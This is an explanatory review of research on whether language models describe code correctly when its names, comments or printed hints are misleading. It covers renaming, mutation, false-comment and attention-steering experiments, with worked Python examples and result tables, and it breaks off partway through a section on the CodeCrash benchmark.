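# How faithfully language models explain code when the context is misleading

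## What counts as a correct account of code

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read source code and describe in plain English what it does. Programmers ask for these descriptions when they review a colleague's work, take over an old system or write documentation, and security analysts ask for them when someone has deliberately made a program hard to read. The people asking usually haven't worked out for themselves what the program does, so they may not notice a wrong description.

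Names and comments in code are one source of wrong descriptions. They guide human readers but have no effect on what the code does, and they can be out of date, careless or deliberately false. A model may repeat what they suggest instead of describing what the program does. Researchers have looked for this effect with several kinds of experiment. Comparing their results requires some agreement on what counts as a correct explanation, which needs careful definition even for a five-line function.

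### Names and behaviour

```python
def average(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result = max(result, v)
    return result
```

An identifier is a name that the programmer gives to a function, parameter, variable or property. The identifiers in this Python function are `average`, `values`, `result` and `v`. The function sets `result` to 0, then goes through the list and replaces `result` with `v` whenever `v` is larger. For the list [2, 4, 9], `result` goes from 0 to 2, 4 and then 9, so the function returns 9, although the average of the list is 5. For [-3, -1] it returns 0, because neither value is larger than 0.

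This computation doesn't depend on the meaning of the word "average". The Python documentation's *Execution model* states that "Names refer to objects". A name is a label the program uses to reach something in memory, and another label would work as well if the program used it consistently. An example in the Python documentation shows this in the instructions that Python executes for a small function with a parameter named `alist`. The instruction that fetches the parameter identifies it as local variable number 0. The listing includes the word `alist` next to the number to help the person reading it.

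Someone could therefore change `average` to `func0`, `values` to `var0` and so on, everywhere they occur, and get the same results as before. Consistent renaming like this is a behaviour-preserving change, meaning the program still does the same thing. The name `max` has to stay because it belongs to Python, and changing it to `var3` in this function alone would cause an error. A name that another program looks up, such as a field in a data file, also has to stay. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming framework called Face/Off, rename only identifiers that the snippet itself defines, and exclude cases where a name affects how the program finds things while it runs or how it interacts with the outside world.

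A mutation, by contrast, is a small deliberate edit that changes what the code does. Replacing `max` with `min` makes the function return 0 for [2, 4, 9] and -3 for [-3, -1], but leaves all four identifiers unchanged.

Human readers and language models do use the words in code, and this usually helps, because most functions called `average` compute an average. As Shen and colleagues point out, descriptive names can help people find certain defects faster, and models learn from human-written code in which names and behaviour tend to match, so some reliance on names is to be expected. Sometimes the name is the only evidence. If the loop above called a function `clean(v)` defined in another file, a reader could not determine from the visible lines what `clean` does. Relying on a name becomes a problem when the visible code is enough to determine the behaviour and the name suggests something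 else, as in this example.

### Three explanations of one function

Suppose a model gives one of three explanations of `average`. Each explanation implies a result for any given list, and we can compare that result with what the function returns.

| Explanation | Implied result for [2, 4, 9] | Implied result for [-3, -1] |
|---|---|---|
| "returns the average" | 5 | -2 |
| "returns the largest value" | 9 | -1 |
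| "returns the largest value, or 0 if none is positive" | 9 | 0 |
| *What the function returns* | 9 | 0 |

"Returns the average" is false, and testing the function on almost any list will show it. "Returns the largest value" is also false, but the error is harder to catch because the description is correct for every list that contains at least one value of 0 or more. A reader who tries a few lists of prices or ages will find nothing wrong. The description fails when every value is negative, and also when the list is empty, since an empty list has no largest value but the function returns 0. This mistake comes from the loop, which looks like the usual way of finding a maximum, except that its starting value is 0 instead of the first element of the list. A neutral name would remove the reason to call the function an average, but readers could still mistake it for one that returns the largest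 value.

The remaining explanation is true, and the function is small enough that one can prove it. If the values are v1 to vn, `result` starts at 0, and each step of the loop replaces it with the larger of itself and the next value. After k steps it therefore equals max(0, v1, …, vk). The function returns max(0, v1, …, vn), which is the largest value if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Real programs rarely allow such a short proof, so researchers more often run tests, which can refute an explanation with one counterexample but seldom prove it.

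Programming teachers have a category for the middle case. They set "Explain in Plain English" questions, which ask students to read a function and describe its purpose, and sort the answers by how much understanding they show. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this scale that includes the "relational error", an answer that shows a grasp of the code's overall purpose but contains an error. "Returns the largest value" fits that description well.

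### Four properties of an explanation

"Correct" covers at least four things that an explanation can have or lack separately.

An explanation of code is faithful, in the sense used here, if its claims about the code's behaviour are true. To someone who is going to use the code, this matters more than any other property of the explanation.

An account of code can be true but incomplete. "Goes through a list and returns a number" is true of `average`, but also of many other functions. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) mutated programs and compared a model's summaries from before and after. Some summaries of the mutated code were false because they still described the old behaviour. Others left out the changed line and were general enough to be true of both versions. Neither kind tells the reader about the change, but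 adding detail would help only with the vague summaries.

Every explanation of code leaves something out. Even "the largest value, or 0 if none is positive" omits that `average` stops with an error if the list contains a piece of text, since Python cannot compare text with a number. How much an explanation may leave out depends on what the reader needs. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, students had to describe a function by proposing a name for it. One student proposed `count_strings` for a function that counts only the strings of a given length. This omission matters because the length condition is most of what distinguishes the function from simpler ones.

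An explanation can also capture intent, which is what the author meant the code to do or what its appearance suggests it should do. Behaviour is what the code does when it runs. For `average`, the evidence about intent conflicts. The name suggests a mean and the loop suggests a maximum. The 0 might be a slip or deliberate, perhaps because the programmer wanted the highest account balance and never a negative figure. An explanation can cover both intent and behaviour, such as "seems meant to find the largest value, but returns 0 when every value is negative". This is probably the most useful answer for a reviewer looking for bugs. An explanation that presents the probable intent as the behaviour is false, even if it guesses the intent correctly.

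An account can also be accurate at every step and miss the code's purpose. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) uses a function similar to `average` that adds up the positive numbers in a list. Its sample of a line-by-line student answer describes setting x to zero, looping from the start to the length of the list, adding the values bigger than zero to x, and returning x. A reader could follow every step without being told that the function returns the sum of the positive values. Models give answers like this too. In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised the game Minesweeper when given a Python class that implements it. After the researchers replaced the names in the code, the model described updates to a grid and to neighbouring cells but never mentioned a game. That second summary might still score well if judged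 on behaviour alone.

Finally, fidelity to the source text means keeping what the programmer wrote, including the names. Suppose a JavaScript version stores the function in a property called `average`. A reconstruction that keeps this name reproduces the text accurately but misleads the next reader. Renaming the property `largestOrZero` describes the function correctly, but it departs from the original and breaks any other code that still uses `average`. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that wrong property names survived in a model's reconstructed code, and allows for two interpretations. The recovered names may be the closest thing to ground truth available, so the model is right to use them, or the model may be failing to apply a skill at correcting names that it shows elsewhere. Which interpretation is right depends on what the person asking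 wanted.

### The other meaning of "faithful"

In interpretability research, which tries to explain how models reach their outputs, "faithful" has a different and well-established meaning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the code experiments, the explanation is about the program rather than the model.

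A model can describe code correctly while misreporting its own reasoning, or the reverse. Suppose a model wrongly says that a function returns the average, and adds that it relied on the function's name. If it did, its report on itself is faithful in the interpretability sense, even though its account of the code is false. Alternatively, a model that has seen the same loop many times in training might produce the right answer from familiarity, then present a step-by-step calculation that played no part in producing it. Its account of the code is then true, but its account of its reasoning is not. Camburu explicitly warns against confusing faithfulness to a model's decision process with giving the correct argument for the task, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts.

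Explanations of code have to be judged differently from explanations of a model's own decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness with answers that people have marked as correct, because an explanation of a model's mistake should reflect the reasoning behind the mistake. Claims about code, however, should be judged against the correct answer, which is also easier to obtain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on differing assumptions. But anyone with a Python interpreter can see what `average` returns for [-3, -1]. In both fields, plausible explanations are risky because they give readers little reason to check them.

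### Three tasks, and what can mislead in them

Researchers give models three tasks with unfamiliar code. The simplest is to explain it in prose, often in a code summary of one or two sentences. Another is to deobfuscate it. Obfuscation makes code hard to read without changing its behaviour. Web developers obfuscate JavaScript, the language of web pages, to discourage copying, and malware writers obfuscate their programs to hide them. An obfuscator typically replaces local names with meaningless ones, moves the program's text and property names into an encoded list called the string table, and replaces each use of them with a call to a function that decodes the entry.

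*Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation* (2026) describes deobfuscation in stages, using a rule-based tool called Webcrack. Webcrack first removes the aliases that disguise the decoder, then the small wrapper functions around it. Next it puts the decoded strings back into the code and deletes the string table and the code that shuffled it. Finally, it removes leftovers such as code that can never run. This restores property names exactly as the programmer wrote them, whether or not they were apt. It can't restore the discarded local names, so a model doing the same job has to invent replacements.

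The third task is to rebuild the program by writing a new, readable one that does the same thing. Ideally, the two programs are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same results on every input. Rebuilding gives the model more freedom than deobfuscation does, because the model doesn't have to keep the original wording.

In all three tasks, the misleading context can be a name, a comment such as `# compute the mean` above the loop, or printed text. The line `print("mean:", result)` runs, but its label doesn't affect the number printed after it. In one program that Khatib and colleagues mutated, the code printed the contents of customers' shopping carts after an old label reading "Wallet:", and GPT-4 reported that it printed wallet balances. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds false comments, false print statements and false hints, which are comments that suggest a plausible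 but wrong conclusion about the result. For `average`, a hint might claim that [2, 4, 9] gives 5. Familiar patterns, such as the maximum-like loop, can mislead even without false text. The wording of the task can matter too, since "deobfuscate this", unlike "write a fresh version", invites a model to preserve what it finds.

Studies differ in what they vary. Renaming studies change the identifiers but keep the behaviour, using either neutral placeholders (anonymous naming) or words that belong to some other function (misleading naming, which Shen and colleagues call "confusing"). Studies with planted text add false comments, messages or hints to code without changing what it computes. They often test the model by output prediction, in which it states what the program returns for a given input without running it. Mutation studies change the behaviour but not the surrounding words, and test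 whether the explanation changes accordingly. When the model's output is a program, researchers vary the obfuscation, then run that program and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. Repeated-run studies give a model one piece of code many times, varying the instructions or the names, to measure how often an error recurs. Studies of people vary the names or comments that programmers see and measure how well they understand the code.

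## Experiments that rename the code

The simplest way to find out how far a model relies on names is to change only the names. An experimenter can take the earlier loop, which returns the largest value in a list or 0 if none is positive, and give its function an accurate name such as `largest_or_zero`, a placeholder such as `func0`, or the false name `average`. All three versions return the same result for any given list, so a model that works from the loop alone should describe them the same way.

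Suppose a model describes a function correctly when it is named `largest_or_zero` but says it returns the mean when it is named `average`. The mistake could come from losing the accurate name or from seeing the false one, and testing the placeholder name `func0` helps to tell which. If the model also fails on `func0`, it needed the accurate name to get the answer, and the false name may have made no difference. If it fails only on `average`, the false name is responsible.

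A placeholder such as `func0` isn't perfectly neutral, because it still shows that it names a function. In *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, every search model lost accuracy with placeholders and lost more with random strings, possibly because the placeholders kept prefixes that distinguish functions from variables.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't show what the wrong answers were. A model might do badly on a function misnamed `average` because the word suggests a mean, or because any mismatch between name and code confuses it. To tell which, researchers have to check whether the wrong answers match the false name.

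### Early results

The first experiments of this kind used small models that mostly classify code or match it to a query. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe a model that proposes names for functions. It correctly proposed "sort" for a sorting routine, but after they renamed one variable from `arr` to `f`, it proposed "open", possibly because `f` often stands for a file in functions that open files.

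Replacing every identifier with a placeholder prevents names from misleading a model, but when Gao and colleagues did this, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python. To keep the useful information in names and discard the misleading part, they trained models to make an additional prediction from the names alone, then removed that prediction's influence from the final answer. For CodeBERT, an early code model, this improved function naming on randomly renamed code by 37.9%, but code classification by only 1.9%.

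Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, replaced names in code with either random strings or misleading real names, such as `aes_encryption` for `bubble_sort`. They measured code search by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the right function always comes first in the results and 50% if it always comes second. For Java, it fell from 70.36% to 17.42% with random strings and 17.03% with misleading names. Both kinds of name lowered the score by about 53 points, and the results differ by only 0.4 points, although Guzmán Lorenzo cites this work as evidence that misleading names do more harm than random ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each altered dataset, which may have taught the models to disregard wrong names.

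### Names taken from another program

Face/Off (Shen and colleagues, September 2026) separates the two effects more clearly. It presents each piece of code under four naming conditions. The first keeps the original names, the "perturbative" condition replaces them with words of similar meaning, and the anonymous condition replaces them with placeholders. The misleading condition takes names from a randomly chosen donor program and matches them by type and order of appearance, so the donor's function name replaces the original function name, its first parameter name replaces the original first parameter name, and so on.

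Because each donor has its own description, the researchers know in advance which false account the names suggest and can look for it in the model's answers. They didn't require the donor to differ in meaning from the original program, so a few donors' names may happen to fit the original, which would make the measured effect smaller.

Shen and colleagues used four tasks. In code-document matching, a model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In code search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they match a query, and in summarisation, it writes one sentence about the code. These three tasks use CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions with their documentation. The fourth task is completing a partly written function from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The larger models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024.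 They also tested an OpenAI embedding model and several smaller models that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the task.

In matching, search and summarisation, every model scored lowest when the names were misleading. GPT-4o-mini's matching accuracy fell from 88.26% with the original names to 79.73% with anonymous names and 67.89% with misleading ones. Almost all of this decline came from the model rejecting true descriptions. With misleading names, it accepted 39.18% of true descriptions, down from 76.51% with the original names, but still rejected 96.59% of false ones. Judging the code by its names would lead to the same mistake, but a rejection doesn't show how the model interpreted the code.

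Shen and colleagues therefore gave the models a choice between two descriptions, the true one and the donor's. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

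This is the clearest evidence in the study that misleading names steer a model toward a particular false description. GPT-4o-mini did exactly as well with placeholders as with the original names, so it didn't need the names to tell the two descriptions apart. With the donor's names, it chose the donor's description almost a quarter of the time, even though the code contained everything the placeholder version did. The result is less clear for GPT-3.5-turbo, because its score had already dropped 11 points with placeholders.

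The choice is artificial, since the model can't answer "neither" and the experimenters supply the false description. A model might pick that description and still never write anything like it unprompted, so summaries are a better test. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of summaries written under misleading names with the true description, the donor's description and an unrelated one. The summaries were closer in wording to the donor's description than to the unrelated one, but closest to the true one. The order was the same when summaries written by the model replaced the human descriptions.

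The names therefore moved the summaries part of the way toward the donor's description, but it is harder to say how many summaries became false. A summary can share words with that description because it makes the same claim, or because it mentions an odd identifier while describing the code correctly. For example, the summary "Despite its name, this doesn't count even numbers" would register as a move toward a donor that counts even numbers.

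### A function called `even_odd_count`

In one example of this steering, the original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its values from their mean. The prompt includes the first line of the body, which adds up the list and divides by its length. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function correctly both with the original names and with placeholders.

In the misleading version, the function is named `even_odd_count` and the variable that holds the mean is named `even_count`. GPT-3.5-turbo's continuation never used the mean. It overwrote `even_count` with a count of the even numbers, counted the odd ones, and returned the difference. For the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0], the original function returns 1.0, but this version returns 0.

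This continuation conflicts with the code the model was given, but it is a milder failure than a false explanation. The start of a function doesn't determine the rest, so the model had to guess what the programmer wanted, partly from the name. It isn't entirely clear what other evidence the model had. Shen and colleagues state that it received only the signature and the start of the body, but their illustration also lists the sample call with the result 1.0 as input. If the model did see that result, returning 0 is much harder to justify.

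In another version of the same example, Shen and colleagues swapped two of the original names, so that the function was called `mean` and the variable holding the mean was called `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned that variable, which failed the tests. They took this as a sign that the model interpreted the variable through its new name, but returning the mean is a sensible way to complete a function called `mean`.

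The completion scores therefore depend partly on how well a model guesses the hidden original. Misleading names lowered every model's score, by 17% to 34% of its original value. Placeholders lowered scores much less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score rose with them, from 86.22% to 89.37%.

### Which names matter, and when they matter less

Shen and colleagues also replaced one identifier at a time and scored the resulting summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference in the same order. Replacing a function's name gave the lowest average score, 16.78, against 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. Function names appeared 1.1 times per snippet on average, less often than parameters or local variables, so the number of changed words doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a function's name is often already a short summary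 of the function.

Wang and colleagues had found something similar in code search, where random function names reduced performance more than random variable names did. In clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, variable names mattered slightly more. The function's name may therefore matter more when the task involves identifying what the code is for.

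Names from outside the snippet are harder to test. If the code calls `clean(v)` and `clean` is defined in another file, renaming the call would break it. Shen and colleagues instead inserted a line such as `var9 = clean` and then called `var9(v)`. The inserted code could itself distract a model, so they ran a control that added a similar but useless block without renaming anything. The useless block alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's matching accuracy from 78.27% to 64.00%. Compared with anonymous code containing such a block, moving the outside names away from where the code used them lowered each of the four models' accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points. It is reasonable for a model to rely on such names, since it can't see the code they refer to.

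To test a case where the name is unnecessary, the researchers asked models for the type of a variable, such as a number, a string or a dictionary. In `user_count = {}`, the braces show that the variable holds a dictionary, even though its name suggests a number. The researchers collected 317 variables from 217 projects, choosing variables whose types followed from the surrounding code. They removed comments and type labels that gave the answer away, then changed only the name of the variable in question.

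| Model | Original name | Anonymous name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

Replacing the original name made no statistically significant difference. The only significant contrast was between misleading and anonymous names. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names, the opposite of what we would expect if they did harm. Shen and colleagues conclude that names have smaller and less consistent effects when the nearby code is enough to determine the answer.

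That may well be right, but the control differs from the main tasks in another way. The researchers renamed everything they could in the main tasks, and the false names reinforced one another, whereas in the control only one name was false and the names around it were accurate. Many of the variables also had simple types that the models almost always identified. Giving every variable in these files a misleading name would be a harder test of the same conclusion.

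### Losing the purpose of a class

Face/Off's code samples are short. Le and colleagues (October 2025) asked models to summarize whole Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark and solutions to competitive-programming problems from a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

When the researchers obscured the names, the scores for GPT-4o's class-level summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 86.2 to 66.4, Qwen3-Coder 480B's from 87.2 to 72.1, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. Scores changed much less on the competition code, where GPT-4o went from 73.4 to 70.1 and no model lost more than 6 points.

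The names in competition code carry little information to begin with. The median variable name is about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval. The algorithms are also easy to recognise. For example, one function compares the characters at opposite ends of a string and writes the smaller of each pair in both places. The models summarised it as turning the string into a palindrome, whether or not the code had meaningful names.

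### Lost intent and false claims

The fall from 87.3 to 58.7 could come from summaries that make false claims about the code, or from summaries that are true but miss what the code was for, such as GPT-4o's description of a Minesweeper class as updates to a grid. Le and colleagues report that summaries of obscured classes often turned into line-by-line descriptions like this, so the failure to convey purpose probably explains much of the fall.

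Under the grading instructions, a summary with "major inaccuracies" and one that "misses most key functionality" both get 2 out of 5, so a score of 2 doesn't show whether a summary is false or vague, even if the judge applies the instructions perfectly. Le and colleagues also combine several kinds of renaming into a single score for obscured code, so these results don't separate the effect of missing names from that of misleading ones.

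Sometimes even a careful reader could not avoid a lower score on renamed code. Suppose a method multiplies any total above 100 by 0.9. With helpful names, a model can say that the method discounts large orders. With placeholders, anyone can say only that it reduces values above 100 by a tenth. That describes the behaviour correctly and completely, but it will match the reference less well. If the names suggested a penalty for late homework, a model might report that instead. The arithmetic would still be correct, and nothing in the code could refute the stated purpose.

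Face/Off's summary scores have the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini's ROUGE-L score fell from 17.81 to 14.44 with anonymous names, and only a little further, to 13.73, with misleading ones. When the same model had to choose between two descriptions, anonymous names didn't lower its score, but misleading names lowered it by 23 points. Word overlap seems to be more sensitive to missing vocabulary than to false claims. GPT-3.5-turbo even kept about 80% of its summary score after the researchers shuffled all the code's tokens.

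### Predicting outputs

Output prediction avoids the question of intent, because the predicted value is either right or wrong. Le and colleagues tested it with four kinds of renaming: placeholders, misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds up numbers, strings of characters that look alike, and terms from an unrelated field such as medicine. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over five runs.

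| Model and code | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, classes | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, classes | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, classes | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, classes | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, competition code | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
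| Qwen3-Coder, competition code | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, competition code | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, competition code | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming usually lowered accuracy, even though the correct output stayed the same. Look-alike strings did the most harm in six of the eight rows, and misleading names in only one. In four rows, misleading names did less harm than placeholders. This doesn't look like the steering in Face/Off. A name like `compute_max` suggests a wrong description of a function, but it leads to a wrong output only if the model calculates the maximum. Look-alike strings make it hard to keep track of which variable is which, which is most of the work in tracing a program by hand.

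The samples are also small. The researchers kept only complicated programs, which left 37 classes and 96 competition solutions. One class is worth 2.7 points, so several of the differences in the upper half of the table amount to one or two programs.

Le and colleagues suspected that names also help models recall answers from training. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output that belonged to the old input. GPT-4o did this on 13 of the competition samples with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, while DeepSeek V3 never did it on competition code. Some of the loss under renaming may therefore come from weaker recall of published problems rather than from names that mislead the model about the code.

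To make such recall less useful, the researchers released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with all four kinds of renaming. Most gaps between original and renamed code on ClassEval-Obf were between 3% and 7%. Its renamings are fixed, however, so a future model could learn them too.

### Tests on newer models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, repeated the output-prediction test on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took common identifiers from 50 popular Python projects and assigned them at random to short functions. The names didn't fit the code, but they weren't chosen to suggest a particular false behaviour. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to about 76%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 99.24% to 98.37%.

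Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that names can have almost no effect on a model in this task. GPT-5.2's large drop in accuracy on renamed code was probably not specific to names, because the model evidently did worse whenever the material differed from the published benchmark. Its accuracy also fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the names but rearranged the code without changing its behaviour, and to about 80% when they changed only the inputs. The smaller GPT-5 Nano scored almost 97% on those same inputs. The researchers used each model's default settings, and other settings might give different results.

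Familiarity also matters for coding agents, which are models that explore a project and edit its files. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) consistently changed the names used throughout whole software projects. For example, `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` elsewhere became `Ledger`. They also reworded the task, reordered definitions and rewrote some code. Together, the four changes reduced the share of bugs that agents fixed by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The agents used models such as GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

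On issues newer than the models, the agents needed more steps after the same changes but succeeded just as often, so the renamed projects weren't inherently too hard for them. On the older issues, the changes probably kept the agents from relying on their memory of where things were. Chen and colleagues found evidence of such memory for more than 65% of the issues with every model they tested. When agents had to answer questions about a project, which is closer to explaining code, the changes lowered the quality of their answers by at most 4.64 points.

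Neither experiment offers the models a donor's description or checks whether their errors follow the new names. The experiments show that newer models can cope with renaming when they calculate an output or explore a project, but don't directly test whether these models give false accounts of code, as older models did in Face/Off. Two other sources provide smaller pieces of evidence. Guzmán Lorenzo saw Claude Opus 4.6 catch some misleading names in readable code, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares ordinary with misleading renaming in reasoning models.

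### Warnings, renaming and retraining

Shen and colleagues tested whether prompts could make models rely less on names in the summary task. One prompt included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. Another told the model that the names might have changed and asked it to replace them with placeholders before answering. A third combined the two. Several scores for misleadingly named code improved, and scores for ordinary code hardly changed, but none of the prompts closed the gap between the two kinds of code.

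We shouldn't expect the renaming step to close the gap. Even a model that follows the instruction perfectly ends up with less information than well-named code would give it, and an ordinary program could do the same renaming more reliably. Renaming would have been very worthwhile for choosing between two descriptions, since three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names. For summaries, it would often remove clues to the code's purpose along with the false names. Someone who already suspects the names might accept that loss, but renaming would be a poor default for code whose names are mostly accurate.

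Fine-tuning involves a similar trade-off. After ordinary training, CodeT5, one of the smaller models, scored 22.64 when summarizing code with original names and 11.69 when the names were misleading. Training it only on anonymous code raised the misleading score to 14.95 but lowered the original score to 20.85. Training it on an equal mixture of original and anonymous code preserved the original score but raised the misleading score to only 12.34, plausibly because the mixture teaches a model to use any names that look informative, including misleading ones.

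It would be better to replace bad names with good ones. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) splits this into finding the identifiers that an obfuscator has changed and proposing suitable names for them. Across 175,864 methods, models were best at finding changed identifiers when they could inspect the surrounding project, but best at recovering names when given a fixed context of the enclosing class and directly connected calls. The tests leave out obfuscators that pick new names from a dictionary. Those names would be hard to detect, because a false name that is also an ordinary word doesn't look like it needs replacing.

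### Steering a model's attention

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes CodeSteer, a method that adjusts a model's attention while it is producing its answer, without changing the code or the model's training. Attention is the set of numerical weights that a language model gives at each step to the preceding pieces of text, or tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the next word. CodeSteer increases the weights of the code that connects a program's input to its output.

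To find that code, CodeSteer first collects everything that can affect the result, then everything that depends on the input, and keeps what appears in both sets. It also adds the conditions that control whether those parts run. In the `average` function, the loop that updates `result` would qualify, while an unused variable set to 7 would not. Each token k then gets a relevance value p(k), and CodeSteer changes its attention weight A(k) as follows:

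A′(k) = A(k) · (p(k) + ε)^β / Σⱼ A(j) · (p(j) + ε)^β

The exponent β sets the strength of the steering, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The sum in the denominator makes the new weights add up to 1. CodeSteer applies this reweighting to about a quarter of the model's attention heads, in some of its last layers. The model still has access to the rest of the program.

Rong and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could judge if a statement about a Java program's result was true. On HumanEval-X, the model got 76.49% of the cases right with the original names. After the researchers renamed the identifiers it got 40.20%, and with steering it got 78.30%. On CruxEval-X, the corresponding figures were 83.11%, 74.51% and 85.48%.

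The recovery on HumanEval-X is striking, but it starts from a score of 40.20%, below the roughly 50% that random guessing would get on true-or-false questions. Failure to understand the code can't alone explain a score that low. The model must have leaned toward wrong answers or failed to give usable ones. Rong and colleagues found that malformed replies were much more common among wrong predictions than among correct ones, so part of what steering restored may have been the ability to produce a proper answer.

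Telling the model in the prompt to focus on the same tokens generally worked less well than steering. Across four kinds of obfuscation combined, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HumanEval-X from 64.01% to 72.99%, while steering raised it to 77.38%. For DeepSeek-6.7B, the prompt lowered the score from 68.29% to 65.91%, while steering raised it to 74.89%. Steering didn't help when the obfuscation rewrote arithmetic or reversed the branches of a condition, because the difficulty in those cases lies inside a single expression.

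These tests replaced names with opaque strings like `m_00lI1`, so the results concern missing cues, not false ones. Steering may not work as well against misleading names, because the code that CodeSteer emphasises contains identifiers, and the model will also attend more to any that are false. The method also needs access to a model's internal weights, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through an interface.

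Rong and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B's written reasoning in a sample of cases where its final answer was correct under all three conditions. Steering reduced the share of cases where the reasoning relied on surface cues from 10.7% to 2.7%, but the share with an unsupported or invented step rose from 24.0% to 28.7%, which was also the share for the original code.

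## Experiments that plant false comments and hints

A comment can mislead in more detail than a name, which has room for only a word or two. It can describe a function in a full sentence and be wrong about a single line or the result for a single input. Comments also go out of date easily, because the program still runs if a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the comment.

In a short student abstract, *Evaluation of Large Language Models on Code Obfuscation*, Swindle, McNealy and colleagues (2024) reported that false documentation misled language models. They mainly studied whether models could recognise obfuscated code and identify what it did. The models noticed changed identifiers, even misleading ones, more readily than they noticed inserted code such as unused variables. When the researchers layered several simple changes, only 20% to 40% of answers were correct. CodeCrash,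 the 2025 benchmark by Lam and colleagues, tests false text on a much larger scale and compares several ways of planting it.

### What a predicted output can show

CodeCrash relies on output prediction. One of its questions uses this function, shown here with its parameter renamed to `text`:

```python
def minimumCost(text: str) -> int:
    ans = 0
    for i in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[i - 1] != text[i]:
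            ans += min(i, len(text) - i)
    return ans
```

The function finds each place where two neighbouring characters differ and adds up the distances from these places to the nearer end of the string. The model has to state what the function returns for `'0011'`. The characters change only once, in the middle, two characters from either end, so the answer is 2.

Anyone can check that answer by running the code, so the researchers don't need a reference description or a model judge, which may have its own biases. The right answer also stays the same whatever comments they add, so they can easily compare a model's accuracy with and without them.

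A correct prediction is weaker evidence that the model understands the function. A model that wrongly thinks `minimumCost` counts the 1s in the string will still correctly answer 2 for `'0011'`, but for `'0111'` the function returns 1, not 3. A model can also describe the function correctly but predict the wrong output because it makes an arithmetic mistake. *CoRE*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, notes that most benchmarks of this type check only the final output of a single implementation. It also tests whether a model gives consistent answers for different programs that do the same thing, and whether it can state the values that variables hold partway through.

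Output prediction is therefore good for detecting whether false text affects a model, but it can't measure how often the same text would produce a false explanation.

### How CodeCrash alters a program

The benchmark has 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 come from CRUXEval, a set of short, model-written Python functions all named `f`. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode. These programs are more complicated, and their functions have meaningful names.

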